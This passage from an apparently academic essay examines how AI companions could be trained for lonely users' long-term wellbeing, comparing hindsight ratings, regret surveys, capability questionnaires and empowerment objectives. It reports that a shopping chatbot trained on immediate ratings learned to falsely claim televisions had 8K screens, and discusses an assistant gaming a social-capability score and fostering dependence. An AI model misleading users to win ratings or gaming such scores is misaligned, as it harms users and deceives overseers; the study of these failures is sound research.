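But long-term loneliness may make people respond less to company, so she might get less relief than an online worker does. The Character.AI survey also found the worst wellbeing among heavy users with small social networks. The survey compares these people with other users, not with how they would have fared without the app, so it can't show whether the app left them better or worse off. Researchers could find out by offering an AI companion to half the people on a waiting list for volunteer visitors, as long as nobody lost their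 place in the queue by accepting.

Developers do not yet have good evidence that AI company harms the most isolated users, or that it helps them for longer than an evening. Applying the results for students and office workers to this group would be a mistake, whether those results show harm or benefit.

### Whether granting Daniel's wish benefits him

Granting a lonely person's wish does benefit them, on average, over the next quarter of an hour, and this should count for something. A hedonist would say that an hour of feeling less lonely is good for Daniel even if he reports no change on a questionnaire the following week, just as a painkiller helps a patient who will be in pain again tomorrow. The experiments measured loneliness immediately after each chat, so the relief could have lasted for ten minutes or for most of the night. If it lasts most of the night without making him worse off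 in other ways, it could add up to a good deal over a year.

Even so, the evidence that AI companions relieve loneliness does not favour reply A over reply B. The companion in De Freitas and colleagues' experiments was caring and friendly, and it worked mainly by making people feel heard. Reply B is also warm, and its question about Daniel's colleague shows that the assistant was listening. These studies don't suggest that Daniel needs a promise of lifelong devotion to feel better tonight. He might get most of the relief from B and keep a better chance of having lunch with someone next week.

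On theories that value friendship for itself, or because people want it, the trials' effects on social contact matter even if mood does not improve. Zhao and colleagues found that participants spent more time with other people but showed no measurable improvement in mood. A hedonist could dismiss that result, while an objective list theorist could call it a gain. Most people who want friends would presumably agree with the list theorist, at least about their own lives.

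Momentary relief also limits how much a developer can learn from a rating. If A would comfort Daniel tonight whether or not it is good for him over the year, his click is only weak evidence that A is better for him in the long run, though it may be quite an accurate measure of how he feels tonight.

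## Hindsight and reflection as training targets

If Daniel's click mostly measures how he feels tonight, a developer could ask him to judge the two replies later, after he has learned more, thought them over, or seen what came of them. His own preferences are still the standard under these proposals, but the developer first tries to remove the mistakes from them.

### Idealised preferences

In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, the economist John Harsanyi distinguishes people's actual preferences from their informed preferences, the ones they would have if they had all the relevant information and made full use of it. In his example, Ron has pneumonia and asks for medicine B, not knowing that B is useless against his type of pneumonia and that medicine A is the best treatment. Ron's informed preference is for A. A doctor who gives him A overrules his request but serves Ron's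 wish to get well.

Harsanyi called such corrected wishes "true preferences" in an essay for the same 1982 collection as Elster's essay on the fox and the grapes. He added that the person must also reason carefully and be in a state of mind suited to rational choice, and someone who hasn't had a real conversation for nine days may not be in that state.

Harsanyi also sets aside spurious preferences, such as a neurotic's compulsion to keep washing his hands, or a taste people have talked themselves into because it is fashionable. A lonely man who has talked himself into thinking friendship isn't worth the trouble may be deceiving himself in the same way. But on addiction, Harsanyi relies on people's own considered judgement. If an addict decides after careful thought that he wants to quit, that is his informed preference even if he can't resist the drug, and Harsanyi would equally accept a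 decision to carry on. He expects most dying patients to want strong painkillers, but he would defer to Freud, who refused them so that he could think clearly.

The philosopher Peter Railton argues that what is good for you is what a fully informed version of you would want you to want in your actual position. In his example, a homesick traveller named Lonnie feels ill and craves milk because it is familiar. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. The informed Lonnie would want him to want clear fluids. Railton's version suits Daniel's case better than Harsanyi's, because a Daniel with plenty of friends might not want an assistant's company himself but still want his lonely self to have some tonight.

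Connie Rosati criticized such accounts in 1995. According to Norlin's (1995) review of her article, she argues that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about. An adviser who had learned everything might have changed so much that his advice no longer meant anything to Daniel. In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu (1997) discusses a related worry, that people's ideals may conflict with what currently motivates them. Beaulieu answers by counting those ideals among their motives.

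Rosati's other objection is harder to answer in Daniel's case. She argues that no single standpoint lets a person appreciate all the lives they might lead. The adviser would have to stop missing friends to know how a quiet life with an AI partner feels to a man who doesn't miss them. But he would have to be someone who would miss close friendship badly to know what it is like. He can't be both at once, and if he lived the two lives in turn, he would remember the first with the tastes he acquired in the second. This is a problem when the options would change the person choosing between them, as they may for Daniel. Ron doesn't face it because he only needs to know which medicine works.

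### Rating advice after the outcome

Ron's kind of mistake is the easiest to correct in training. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) points out that people who rate advice straight away have to guess how it will turn out, and that the advice influences their guess. An assistant can therefore earn a better rating by making people too optimistic. The paper's method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, shows raters a likely outcome before they rate the advice.

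They define a user's utility by what happens to the user and by θ, the user's underlying preferences. Two estimates of it are then possible:

- foresight value = expected utility, given θ and what the user believes after the conversation
- hindsight value = expected utility, given θ and a separate model's prediction of what will happen

The assistant can raise the foresight value by misleading the user. If the developer keeps the conversation out of the predicting model's prompt, misleading the user can't raise the hindsight value, though the prediction may still be wrong.

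In the main experiment, Liang and colleagues trained a shopping chatbot in four steps:

1. A simulated customer asks the chatbot about three products. The chatbot can see a table of their features, but the customer can't.
2. The customer buys one of them or nothing.
3. The customer learns how the purchase turned out, for example whether the television has the 8K screen they needed.
4. A language model playing the customer compares two such episodes and picks the better one. Training then uses these choices as it would use human ratings.

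For comparison, they trained other chatbots on choices made before the third step. They used 10,000 training comparisons in each of three settings: shopping, restaurants and online courses. To measure how well a shopper had really done, they scored buying nothing as 0 and buying an unsuitable product as −1. A suitable purchase scored the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so someone who paid \$1,000 when the cheapest suitable product cost \$800 got 0.8.

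Training the chatbot on immediate ratings raised satisfaction but pushed utility below zero. The chatbot learned to claim that televisions had 8K screens when they didn't. Training it with hindsight raised both satisfaction and utility. Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people to use chatbots trained each way.

| Result with human shoppers | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
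|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction right after deciding (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, from buyers' choices to keep or return the product | 64% | 23% |

People were at first almost equally satisfied with the two chatbots, although one left them much worse off. This is strong evidence that hindsight can expose bad advice when people can later discover a clear fact. But the participants' needs were more fixed than Daniel's, because the researchers told them what they needed, so nobody could come to prefer a television without an 8K screen.

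Much of the 2026 work on hindsight training concerns AI agents that carry out tasks. In *HINT-SD* (2026), a model reviews a failed attempt and writes feedback for the step where a correction would help. *Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters* (2026) describes a method that re-evaluates each action using the feedback the agent received after taking it. In both, hindsight means knowing what an action led to, and neither method requires a person to say later whether they were glad of the action.

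### Asking people what they regret

Asking real people is slower. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a browser extension that asks users to rate a chatbot conversation soon after it happens and again when a related email arrives, such as a booking confirmation after a chat about travel. In a two-week trial, eight people rated 71 conversations twice, on average 44 hours apart. Their trust in the reply changed in 40 cases and fell in 32 of them. One participant had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy that ChatGPT had described, then learned that it no longer applied.

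Only the drop in trust was statistically significant (p = 0.045), and a result that close to the threshold is weak when researchers test five measures on eight people. About 69% of the captured conversations were about homework. The email trigger also suits travel better than loneliness, because losing touch with a friend doesn't generate a confirmation email.

*Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, calls on developers to offer at least one mode trained and tested for users' long-term wellbeing. Users who chose it could agree to answer questions days or weeks later about regret, clarity and progress towards their goals. Researchers could also use established questionnaires such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale. Developers would first use the answers to evaluate the assistant, and would train on them only after showing that the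 measures were valid.

Anderson and colleagues give the example of a user who keeps asking for reassurance about someone's ambiguous romantic signals. "They're probably just busy" may be a good answer once. Repeated for weeks, it can stop the user from facing the facts, but a rater who sees one reply at a time would never mark it down. The researchers suggest three kinds of training signal, each requiring more resources than the last. The first is a score for single replies, based on features that psychologists link to wellbeing, such as helping someone tolerate uncertainty. The second comes from a model trained to predict from part of a conversation how things will eventually turn out. The third compares whole series of conversations by how much people regretted them.

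Anderson and colleagues would also let users choose the assistant's role. A concierge does what the user asks, a collaborator thinks the problem through with them, and a coach challenges them. The assistant would give brief reasons when it disagreed, and the user could overrule it or switch roles. They offer this choice to answer the charge of paternalism, though they admit that defaults and labels can still steer people.

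Choosing the assistant's role would help a man whose wishes conflict. On a Sunday afternoon, Daniel might choose the coach because he knows what he is like at eleven at night. Harsanyi's addict does something similar when he asks a doctor for help. But the man who has given up on people would choose the concierge and get reply A, because his choice depends on the same wishes that the follow-up questions are supposed to check.

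Developers could also measure long-term value badly. Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, recall that platforms at first optimized recommendation systems for clicks and likes. Platforms later turned to long-term value, but mostly measured it by whether people kept using the service. An assistant that Daniel couldn't give up would score very well on that measure.

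### When Daniel looks back with approval

A rater who had seen the company later retire the model would probably mark reply A down for one fault, its promise that the assistant would always be there.

Hindsight is less useful if Daniel's standards have changed. Liang and colleagues' two formulas differ in their assumptions about the world but share the same θ, so correcting the user's beliefs leaves their preferences unchanged. If θ changes as Daniel uses the assistant, he may no longer miss his colleague by the time he answers the follow-up question, and he would then honestly say that he doesn't regret a month of evenings with the assistant.

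There is some evidence that this can happen. In the three-week trial in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, people were more inclined to take personal problems to friends and family than to an AI. This gap was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale with flattering AI than with neutral AI. The effect is small, but a shift in this direction would make people regret lost company less. Kanwal and Tran also cite experiments in which people came to value an option more after choosing it, and the rejected one less. Answers to a follow-up question may partly reflect this change too.

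People can also fail to regret serious harm. Sharma and colleagues describe about 50 cases in which Claude's users seemed to have adopted false beliefs and often acted on them. Some lost money or damaged relationships. Yet most still held the belief and expressed no regret, so asking about regret would have missed these cases.

Reflection has a similar limit. In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), a language model guides users through a dialogue to work out what they value and how an AI should act. The dialogue could help Daniel notice that he wants comfort tonight and friends by summer. But like Bruckner's test of endorsement, it will often accept a wish that he holds calmly because he has stopped imagining anything else.

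Hindsight can also undervalue good advice. Suppose reply B encourages Daniel to invite his colleague to dinner and she says no. He may regret having listened, even if it was worth trying. Averaging over many users would remove most of the effect of bad luck, but not the effect of a change in standards that they all share.

### Asking again after a spell of company

Khader's third condition, that the person might change the preference after experiencing better circumstances, suggests a stronger test. Researchers could arrange some real company for Daniel and then ask him again.

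Researchers could recruit lonely people who already talk to an assistant in the evenings. Participants would first choose between pairs of replies like A and B to messages they had actually sent. Half of them, picked at random, would then have dinner every week for three months with the same small group, while the other half waited their turn. Afterwards, everyone would judge the same pairs again. The waiting group is needed for comparison because people's tastes also change with time and with use of the assistant.

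Deciding what to ask the second time is harder. After three months of dinners, Daniel may pick B because he is no longer lonely. That wouldn't show that A was bad for him on the nights he spent alone, so researchers should also ask which reply he wishes the assistant had given him back then. This is close to Railton's question, except that the adviser is a real person. Rosati's objection applies here too, because a man with friends may have forgotten what those nights were like. The researchers could ask a third time, some months after the dinners end. If Daniel goes straight back to A, the dinners probably changed his mood or circumstances more than his view of the two replies. If he still prefers B, he has probably learned something from the dinners.

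Recruitment would be hard because the man who has given up on people is the one researchers most need and the least likely to sign up for dinners. Paying participants might bring in some people like him. A dull group could also reinforce his low opinion of people, so the researchers would need to check that participants had enjoyed themselves.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 85% of lonely users choose A at first and that having company lowers this to 70%, while the waiting list stays at 85%. The study would need about 120 people in each group at the end to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Zhang and colleagues kept only 37% of their participants for a year, and at that rate the study would have to recruit about 650 people. If 80% stayed for the three months, 300 would be enough. If the dinners cost \$600 per person, including those for the waiting list, and surveys cost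 \$100, a study of 300 people would cost \$210,000 before salaries. If the 240 who stayed each rated 20 pairs after their dinners, each rating would cost about \$44, compared with Lambert's estimate of a dollar or more for an ordinary one.

Denton and colleagues warn that studies that follow people over time are hard to scale, and that their results usually arrive too late to influence how developers build a model. But a developer wouldn't need to run this study for every user, because it could use the results to correct the ratings it collects more easily. In the example, the score gap in favour of A falls from 1.73 to 0.85, so the developer could subtract about 0.9 from the scores of replies like A when the user seems lonely. A would still score higher, and with the penalty weight β at 0.1, the trained model would still produce it almost every time, so the correction matters most where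 the original gap is small.

If a developer skipped the dinners and simulated Daniel, as Liang and colleagues simulated shoppers, the simulation could easily be wrong about how the dinners would change him. *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (2026) describes improving simulated users by comparing their behaviour with that of the real user in a recorded conversation. By that standard, the best simulation of Daniel reproduces his current preferences. If the developer told it to respond as though he had had three months of dinners, its answer would come mostly from what other people have written about loneliness. Simulation worked for the shoppers because whether a television has an 8K screen doesn't depend on the customer, whereas this simulation would have to predict a change in Daniel himself. Once a few hundred real people had given ratings before and after a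 spell of company, researchers could train a simulator on those ratings and test it on people it hadn't seen.

### If the preference survives

Suppose Daniel enjoys the dinners and still wants the assistant as his partner. He knows what a language model is, and he has thought about it calmly. A defender of preferences will say that this wish should be respected. Better conditions didn't change it, so it is no longer clear that Khader's third condition holds, and Daniel has now had the opportunity that Begon requires. Someone who still objects can't attribute the wish to ignorance or a lack of alternatives, and has to claim to know better than Daniel what is good for him.

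His preference is now also better evidence of what is good for him. In the earlier example with invented numbers, a lonely user's choice of A raised the probability that A was better for him to only 60%. Suppose that after some time in company, 90% of the people A is better for would still choose it, but only 30% of the people it is worse for would. If Daniel still chooses A, the odds that it is better for him triple from 1.5 to 4.5, and the probability rises to 82%. Three months may still have been too short to change his preference after years of being alone.

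An objective list theorist may reply that a life without close friends lacks something important, no matter how well informed the person who prefers it is. That may be true, but this argument is about the value of friendship and would apply equally to someone who had never been lonely.

However, the wish that survives may be for something other than reply A. An informed Daniel would know that no company can guarantee that the assistant will always be there, so he might prefer a third reply, in which the assistant agrees to be his partner but tells him that it could change or disappear. Researchers should include such a reply in the study, because people who choose A over B may want the partner without needing a promise that it will stay.

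## Capabilities and wellbeing scores as training targets

Hindsight and reflection still rely on Daniel's judgment of his own life. A developer could instead measure how his life is going and train the assistant to improve that. The developer would have to decide what to measure, and the same person can score well on one available questionnaire and badly on another.

### Loneliness, mood and contact

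In *Differences in Loneliness and Social Isolation among Community-Dwelling Older Adults*, Oe and Tadaka (2023) surveyed older people in Japan with two common questionnaires. On the short UCLA Loneliness Scale, people report how often they lack companionship, feel left out and feel isolated from others. On the Lubben Social Network Scale, they instead report how many relatives they see or hear from each month, how many they could call on for help, and how many they could talk to about private matters, then answer the same questions about friends. Researchers usually treat a Lubben score below 12 out of 30 as a sign of social isolation. According to *Social factors and the prevalence of social isolation*, such a score means a person has, on average, fewer than two people for each of these purposes.

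A third questionnaire, the WHO-5, measures mood and energy. In the WHO (2024) version, people report how much of the past two weeks they felt cheerful, calm and active, woke up rested, and had interesting things in their daily lives. A score below 50 out of 100 suggests poor mental wellbeing. None of the five statements mentions other people.

Suppose Daniel fills in all three in January, spends six months with an assistant that gives replies like A, and fills them in again in July. The scores are invented.

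| Questionnaire | Range | January | July |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCLA, three items | 3 to 12, higher is lonelier | 11 | 6 |
| WHO-5 | 0 to 100, higher is better | 32 | 64 |
| Lubben | 0 to 30, higher means more contacts | 10 | 7 |

Daniel feels much better but has lost touch with a friend. A developer training for the first two scores would keep reply A, while one training for the third would drop it. Because loneliness depends on what he wants, Daniel's UCLA score improves if he stops wanting friends. It also improves if he counts the assistant as companionship. His Lubben score would also rise by three points, back to 10, if he counted the assistant as a friend he hears from, could ask for help and could confide in. Any developer using these scales would have to specify that only people count.

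Real data also show that loneliness is only loosely related to social contact. Oe and Tadaka found that people living alone scored about 13 on the Lubben social network scale, against 17 for people living with others. That gap was roughly 0.6 standard deviations, while the gap in loneliness was only about 0.3. In a Japanese validation study cited in *Investigating the relationships of different social media platform use with life satisfaction*, the full 20-item UCLA loneliness scale had a correlation of −0.58 with the quality of people's social networks, so the two shared about a third of their variation.

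Which score to use depends partly on the theory of wellbeing. A hedonist would want something like the WHO-5, taken often. The UCLA scale suits a desire theorist better because it compares the relationships people have with those they want, while the Lubben scale measures social ties, which many objective list theorists value. All three measure how people live or feel at the time, so a man who chooses to live alone and a man whom nobody invites could have the same Lubben score.

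### A formal model of benefit

London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, turn Sen and Nussbaum's ideas into a formal model of what it takes for an AI system to benefit someone. They describe a way of living as a list of functionings, b, which depends on four things:

b = f(x; s, c)

Here x stands for the person's resources, s for the society they live in, c for their characteristics, and f for how they use what they have. Daniel's resources include his pay, his phone and the assistant. His characteristics include his conversational skills and his nerve. Whether people at his office eat lunch together is part of s.

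London and Heidari then define the following:

- Q, his freedom, is the set of all the ways of living he could reach.
- Q*, his real freedom, is the part of Q in which he reaches a minimum level of every fundamental capability, for which they use Nussbaum's ten.
- v, his values, rates a way of living separately on each of his goals, according to his informed and considered view.
- M, his maximal lives, contains the lives in Q that no other life in Q beats. One life beats another if it is at least as good for every goal and better for at least one.

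They use u for any other preference, such as a strong desire he hasn't weighed against his values. His click on A at eleven at night may express u rather than v.

An interaction is permissible only if it does not empty Q* and, for every life in M, leaves him able to reach one at least as good by his values. A benefit is weak if it improves his options only according to u. A meaningful benefit must improve his basic capabilities or his maximal lives.

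An invented example shows how an assistant could do the first without the second. Daniel has two goals, work and company, and the table rates four possible lives for him on each goal.

| Way of living | Work | Company | Appeal tonight (u) | Available in January | Available in July |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal hours, weekly dinners with his colleague | 5 | 7 | 5 | Yes | No |
| Long hours, few people | 8 | 3 | 3 | Yes | Yes |
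| Normal hours, evenings alone | 5 | 2 | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Normal hours, evenings with the assistant as his partner | 5 | 5 | 9 | No | Yes |

By July he has an option that appeals to him more than anything he had in January, so he has received a weak benefit. But he has lost the dinners, and no option still open to him scores at least 5 for work and at least 7 for company, so the interaction fails the second condition. A developer would have to establish that replies like A caused him to lose his colleague, which is only an assumption in this example.

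The model is useful because it separates the appeal of a new option from its value, but it is less useful for detecting slow losses. London and Heidari treat values as fixed and describe a person only at the time of the interaction. If six months with the assistant led Daniel to rate its company at 7, the second condition would hold again. The first condition doesn't depend on his values, but it is easy to meet, because a man who sees nobody still has real freedom as long as he could reach one decent life. Detecting a decline in Daniel's social skills would require measuring them repeatedly.

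London and Heidari don't intend anyone to automate compliance with the model, and expect serious ethical and technical problems if someone tried. They also think it is rarely acceptable to override a person's choice. One of their examples is a friend who pulls a distracted man off the wrong train because there is no time to explain, which is rarely true for an assistant.

### Questions about affiliation

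To train for the capability of affiliation, a developer would need to turn it into questions that people can answer. The Lubben scale already covers part of it with questions about whom people could call on for help. Other questions could cover the opportunities and skills that friendship depends on.

| Part of the capability | Possible question |
|---|---|
| People to call on | If you were ill this week, how many people could you ask to bring you food? |
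| Chances to meet | On how many evenings next week could you be with someone if you wanted to? |
| Skill | When you last talked to someone you didn't know well, did you keep the conversation going? |
| Confidence | How sure are you that you could invite an acquaintance to lunch? |
| Someone to care for | How many people would turn to you if they had a bad day? |

Confidence is worth asking about separately, because a companion that never turns Daniel down could make him more or less willing to risk a refusal. Oe and Tadaka found that people with less confidence in their ability to get things done were lonelier and more isolated, and that the link was stronger among people who lived alone. Their survey covers one point in time, so loneliness may have lowered people's confidence as much as low confidence made them lonely.

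New questions need testing, so a developer might combine them with a validated measure. The best known is ICECAP-A, which has one question on each of five capabilities: stability, attachment, autonomy, achievement and enjoyment. Attachment covers love, friendship and support. *Proxy responses to ICECAP-A* explains that the answers use phrases such as "I am able to" and "I can have", so that people report their opportunities and not just what they do. Al-Janabi and colleagues developed the measure from interviews with the British public about what mattered in their lives. *A longitudinal assessment of the responsiveness of the ICECAP-A* describes its later use in a randomised trial of treatment for knee pain.

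There is some evidence that the ICECAP-A measures what it should. In *An investigation of the construct validity of the ICECAP-A capability measure*, a survey of 418 British adults, its scores correlated slightly more strongly with people's perceived freedom than measures of health or happiness did. But the attachment question has only four possible answers, so a developer could miss small changes. Someone with an AI partner might also sincerely answer that he can have all the love and support he wants.

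People may not separate what they can do from what they do, either. *Do capability and functioning differ?* redesigned ICECAP-A to ask about each. Asking about both would help distinguish the hermit from the man nobody invites. If Daniel reported seeing fewer people but having as many chances to see them as before, he might have chosen quieter evenings. If he reported fewer of both, the developer would have more reason to worry.

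### Control over one's surroundings

Some computer scientists hope to avoid lists of capabilities by training an assistant to increase a person's empowerment, a measure of how much the person's actions affect what happens next. An early version, *AvE* (2020), was meant to help people without working out their goals.

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) develops this into a method that works in more complicated settings. It measures empowerment as mutual information, which is how much knowing a person's action reduces an observer's uncertainty about the future, on average, in bits. Suppose Daniel is equally likely to write to his colleague or not. If he writes, they have lunch with probability 0.8, and if he doesn't, they never do, so overall they have lunch 40% of the time. An observer's uncertainty about lunch is 0.97 bits before learning what Daniel did and 0.36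 bits on average afterwards, so his empowerment is 0.61 bits. If his colleague never answered, it would be zero.

The method trains a neural network to estimate this quantity from experience and rewards the assistant for increasing it, both now and later. The experiments involved no real people. In a simulated kitchen, a program that imitated a human cook worked with an assistant, and the team scored 91 with this assistant and 69 with one that moved at random. The paper also proves that, over a long enough horizon, high empowerment guarantees a certain average level of success if people's possible goals are spread evenly over all outcomes.

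However, control is a poor proxy for friendship. Suppose the assistant can play either of two characters and Daniel picks one at random each night. He always gets the one he picks, so his choice carries a full bit, more than choosing whether to write to a colleague who may say no. If she came round every Friday whether or not he wrote, that choice would carry zero bits. Yet a friend who comes without being asked is surely worth having, because a good part of friendship lies in what the other person does of their own accord.

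The 2024 method also departs from the idea of a capability because it measures how much influence people's actual actions have, not the most influence they could have. If Daniel never writes to invite his colleague, having that option adds nothing to his score, even if she would gladly come. The paper warns that empowerment can conflict with what people want. A couple who have a child have fewer options for their holidays, but nobody wants an assistant to discourage couples from having children for that reason.

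Later work is closer to language models and to Sen's ideas. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) trained a coding assistant to write the predictable part of a program and stop where the programmer has a real decision to make. In practice, they trained it on the longest continuation that another model could predict well enough. In a test with 18 people, 78% preferred it to a comparison assistant. A similar assistant might draft the greeting of Daniel's message to his colleague and leave the rest to him, which could spare him the regret of sending words that don't sound like his own. But the evidence that the coding assistant helped was again what users preferred and accepted.

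Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, object that mutual information has no clear link to achieving goals. Inspired by Sen, they measure power by how many possible goals a person could attain:

power = log₂ of the sum of C² over all possible goals

where C is the chance of attaining a goal, discounted for delay. Someone who could attain any of eight goals with certainty and without delay has 3 bits of power. When they combine the power of several people, they give extra weight to those who have least, which would favour isolated users over well-connected ones.

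But their formula gives every goal the same weight. Ignoring delay, suppose Daniel has a 0.8 chance of making a close friend and could certainly attain three other goals. His power is log₂(0.64 + 3), or 1.86 bits. If the assistant lowers his chance of friendship to 0.2 but adds one new goal he can certainly attain, such as a choice of bedtime stories, his power rises to log₂(0.04 + 4), or 2.01 bits. Heitzig and Potham avoid a list partly because London and Heidari's is hard to compile, but without one, their formula can't weight friendship above bedtime stories.

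Helping one person can also reduce someone else's control. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) trained assistants in small simulated worlds with a user and a bystander. The bystander lost control in 27% to 96% of those worlds, depending on the conditions. Daniel's colleague is also a bystander, and an assistant that prompted him to invite her every day would not benefit her.

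### A constraint on helpfulness

None of these measures seems good enough to maximise by itself. An assistant trained only to expand Daniel's social life might turn a question about a spreadsheet into advice to join a choir. A more modest objective would keep ratings and add a limit:

maximise: average rated helpfulness − β × KL(assistant ‖ starting model)

subject to: average social capability after six months ≥ its average with a reference version

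Social capability here means the score on the questions about affiliation. The developer asks users how helpful a reply was, rather than how engaging, because relationship-seeking models gain less on helpfulness ratings than on engagement ratings. The limit on loss of social capability is a separate constraint because, in a weighted sum, a large enough gain in helpfulness could offset any loss of friends.

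This objective would let an assistant keep a ninety-year-old woman company in the evenings if her social capability didn't fall. It might rule out replies like A for people like Daniel if such replies turned out to make them lose friends. Since an average can hide opposite effects between groups, the developer should apply the limit separately to isolated users.

The choice of reference version also matters. If each release only has to match the last one, ten releases could each cause a loss of 0.05 standard deviations, too small to notice, and together cause a loss of half a standard deviation. Comparing every release with the same fixed version would prevent this, though the developer would have to keep that old model running for some volunteers.

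### How many people a test would need

To check the constraint, a developer would randomly assign users to two versions and compare their scores. With equal groups, a 5% significance threshold and an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of d standard deviations, the number of people needed in each group is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

Detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations requires about 1,600 people per group, and detecting 0.05 requires about 6,300. Effects of this size are realistic, since giving up AI for two weeks changed loneliness by 0.10. A fall of 0.05 in wellbeing would move an average person only from the 50th percentile to the 48th, but across an assistant's millions of users it could add up to a great deal of harm.

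Finding no significant fall isn't enough to satisfy the constraint. With 1,000 people per group, the margin of error is about 0.09, so a developer could find no significant difference even if the new version caused a fall of 0.08. A better test is whether the data rule out a fall of more than, say, 0.05. If the versions are equally good, an 80% chance of passing this test also requires about 6,300 people per group.

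The developer would have to recruit extra people to allow for dropout. If only 37% stayed, as in the year-long survey of Character.AI users, it would need about 17,000 recruits per group. Measuring everyone at the start reduces the number who must finish the study. If starting and final scores have a correlation of 0.7, adjusting for the starting scores roughly halves that number, to about 3,200 per group.

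A large company could measure how a whole version of a model affects users' social capability, but not how a single reply does. Suppose a version lowers social capability by 0.05 standard deviations over six months, and 300 replies contribute equally to the loss. Each reply then lowers it by about 0.00017 standard deviations. Detecting an effect 300 times smaller takes 300² times as many people, or about 565 million per group. Standard RLHF needs a score for each reply, so the developer can't simply replace the preference model's score with a change in Daniel's social life.

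The developer could instead build two versions that differ in one habit, such as promising always to be there, and test them against each other. If the version that makes this promise did worse, the developer could penalise such promises in every later model. This rule about a kind of reply would rest on evidence from thousands of people. It would still be crude, because a promise that harms people on average may comfort some of them without harming them.

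### Quicker signs of flourishing

Six months is a long time to wait, so earlier signs would help. In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) discuss some possibilities. The group, which includes researchers from Oxford, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, wants developers to build AI that actively supports flourishing as well as avoiding harm. They don't want preferences to be the only target, but they want users and communities to decide what flourishing means for them.

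They suggest looking for immediate changes in how independent, competent and connected to others people feel. They would also count an assistant as successful if it helps someone do a task and learn to do it alone. It might help Daniel word an invitation in March, comment on his draft in April, and have nothing to add by May. This seems a better sign than engagement, because he would need the assistant less as things went well. A developer would still have to show in a long study that such signs predict who has friends later. Even then, training directly on them could make them less predictive, because an assistant might learn to make Daniel feel connected without connecting him to anyone.

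Wellbeing benchmarks are less developed. Laukkonen and colleagues note that current ones, such as the Flourishing AI Benchmark, mostly consist of single questions and answers. An assistant could score highly by answering questions about the value of friendship well, yet still keep Daniel at home every night for a year. Such a benchmark can identify models that give bad advice, but it can't replace following people over time. *Positive Alignment* is a research agenda and reports no trial.

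### Objections to measuring people's lives

A developer may replace a model before a six-month study of it ends, so it makes sense to test habits, such as promising to stay forever, instead of particular releases. A result about such promises would probably apply to next year's model too, even though that model will differ from today's in many ways. If a later model combined the same habit with a much better memory, the developer would need to test the habit again.

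Questions about friends and confidants are also intrusive, and lonely people may not want a technology company to have the answers. Collecting data from phones instead wouldn't help much. *Sensor-Based Assessment of Social Isolation and Loneliness in Older Adults* explains that researchers judge sensors against questionnaires, and many users would find the sensors more intrusive. But the constraint requires only group averages. A university could hold the answers and tell the company how the two groups compared, so nobody training the assistant would learn anything about Daniel. The remaining problem is that volunteers may be less isolated or less attached to the assistant than people who refuse.

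Using a score to choose which model to release creates an incentive to game it. An assistant could raise Daniel's score by encouraging him to count the man at the corner shop as a friend. This incentive is weaker than in ordinary RLHF, because training doesn't reward the assistant for each answer he gives. A developer can also mistake luck for improvement. If it tested 20 equally good versions on 6,300 people each and kept the one with the best score, that version would look about 0.02 standard deviations better than average by luck alone. Testing it on new people removes this bias. To catch inflated answers, researchers could ask someone who knows the user to rate them too. *Proxy responses to ICECAP-A* examines such ratings, but the most isolated users may have nobody who could provide them.

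A list of capabilities can apply one culture's idea of a good life to another. *The Relative Impacts of Disease on Health Status and Capability Wellbeing* contrasts Nussbaum, who prefers one list for everyone, with Sen, who would draw up a list for each setting. The five capabilities in ICECAP-A came from interviews in Britain. The Chinese version replaced "love/friendship" with "kindness", according to *Capability wellbeing of parents caring for children with rare diseases*. That study also had to weight the answers by what British people value because no Chinese weights existed. Receiving kindness is different from having a friend, and an assistant might affect them differently.

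The constraint avoids part of this problem because it compares similar people using two versions of the assistant and doesn't require anyone to reach a set level. Nuns with few contacts would lower the average in both groups equally. The choice of questions still matters, so people from each place where the assistant is used, including isolated people, should help write them.

Self-reports can adapt just as preferences do. ICECAP-A scores in the British survey didn't distinguish between people in more and less deprived neighbourhoods. This may be because neighbourhoods make little difference to what people can do, or because people in poorer areas judge their opportunities by what is normal around them. Random assignment wouldn't solve this problem, because if replies like A lower Daniel's standard for what counts as a friend, he may report as much friendship as someone in the other group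 who has more of it.

Concrete questions should suffer less from this. A change in standards is less likely to affect answers to "Who did you eat with last week?" than answers to "Can you have friendship?" Researchers could also invite both groups to the same free dinner and count who came. Some people would stay away because they like being alone, but random assignment should put about the same number of them in each group. A clearly lower turnout among people who had spent six months with A would suggest that they had lost interest or confidence, even if their questionnaires showed no change.

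## When an assistant may decline what a lonely user asks for

Suppose a developer runs the long study and finds that replies like A leave lonely people with fewer friends, on average. The developer still has to decide whether that finding gives it the right to refuse an adult who asks for such a reply.

Paternalism means interfering with someone's choices for their own good without their consent. Hiding a drinker's whisky to protect his liver is paternalistic, but hiding his car keys to protect other drivers is not. Most people accept much more paternalism towards children than towards adults like Daniel.

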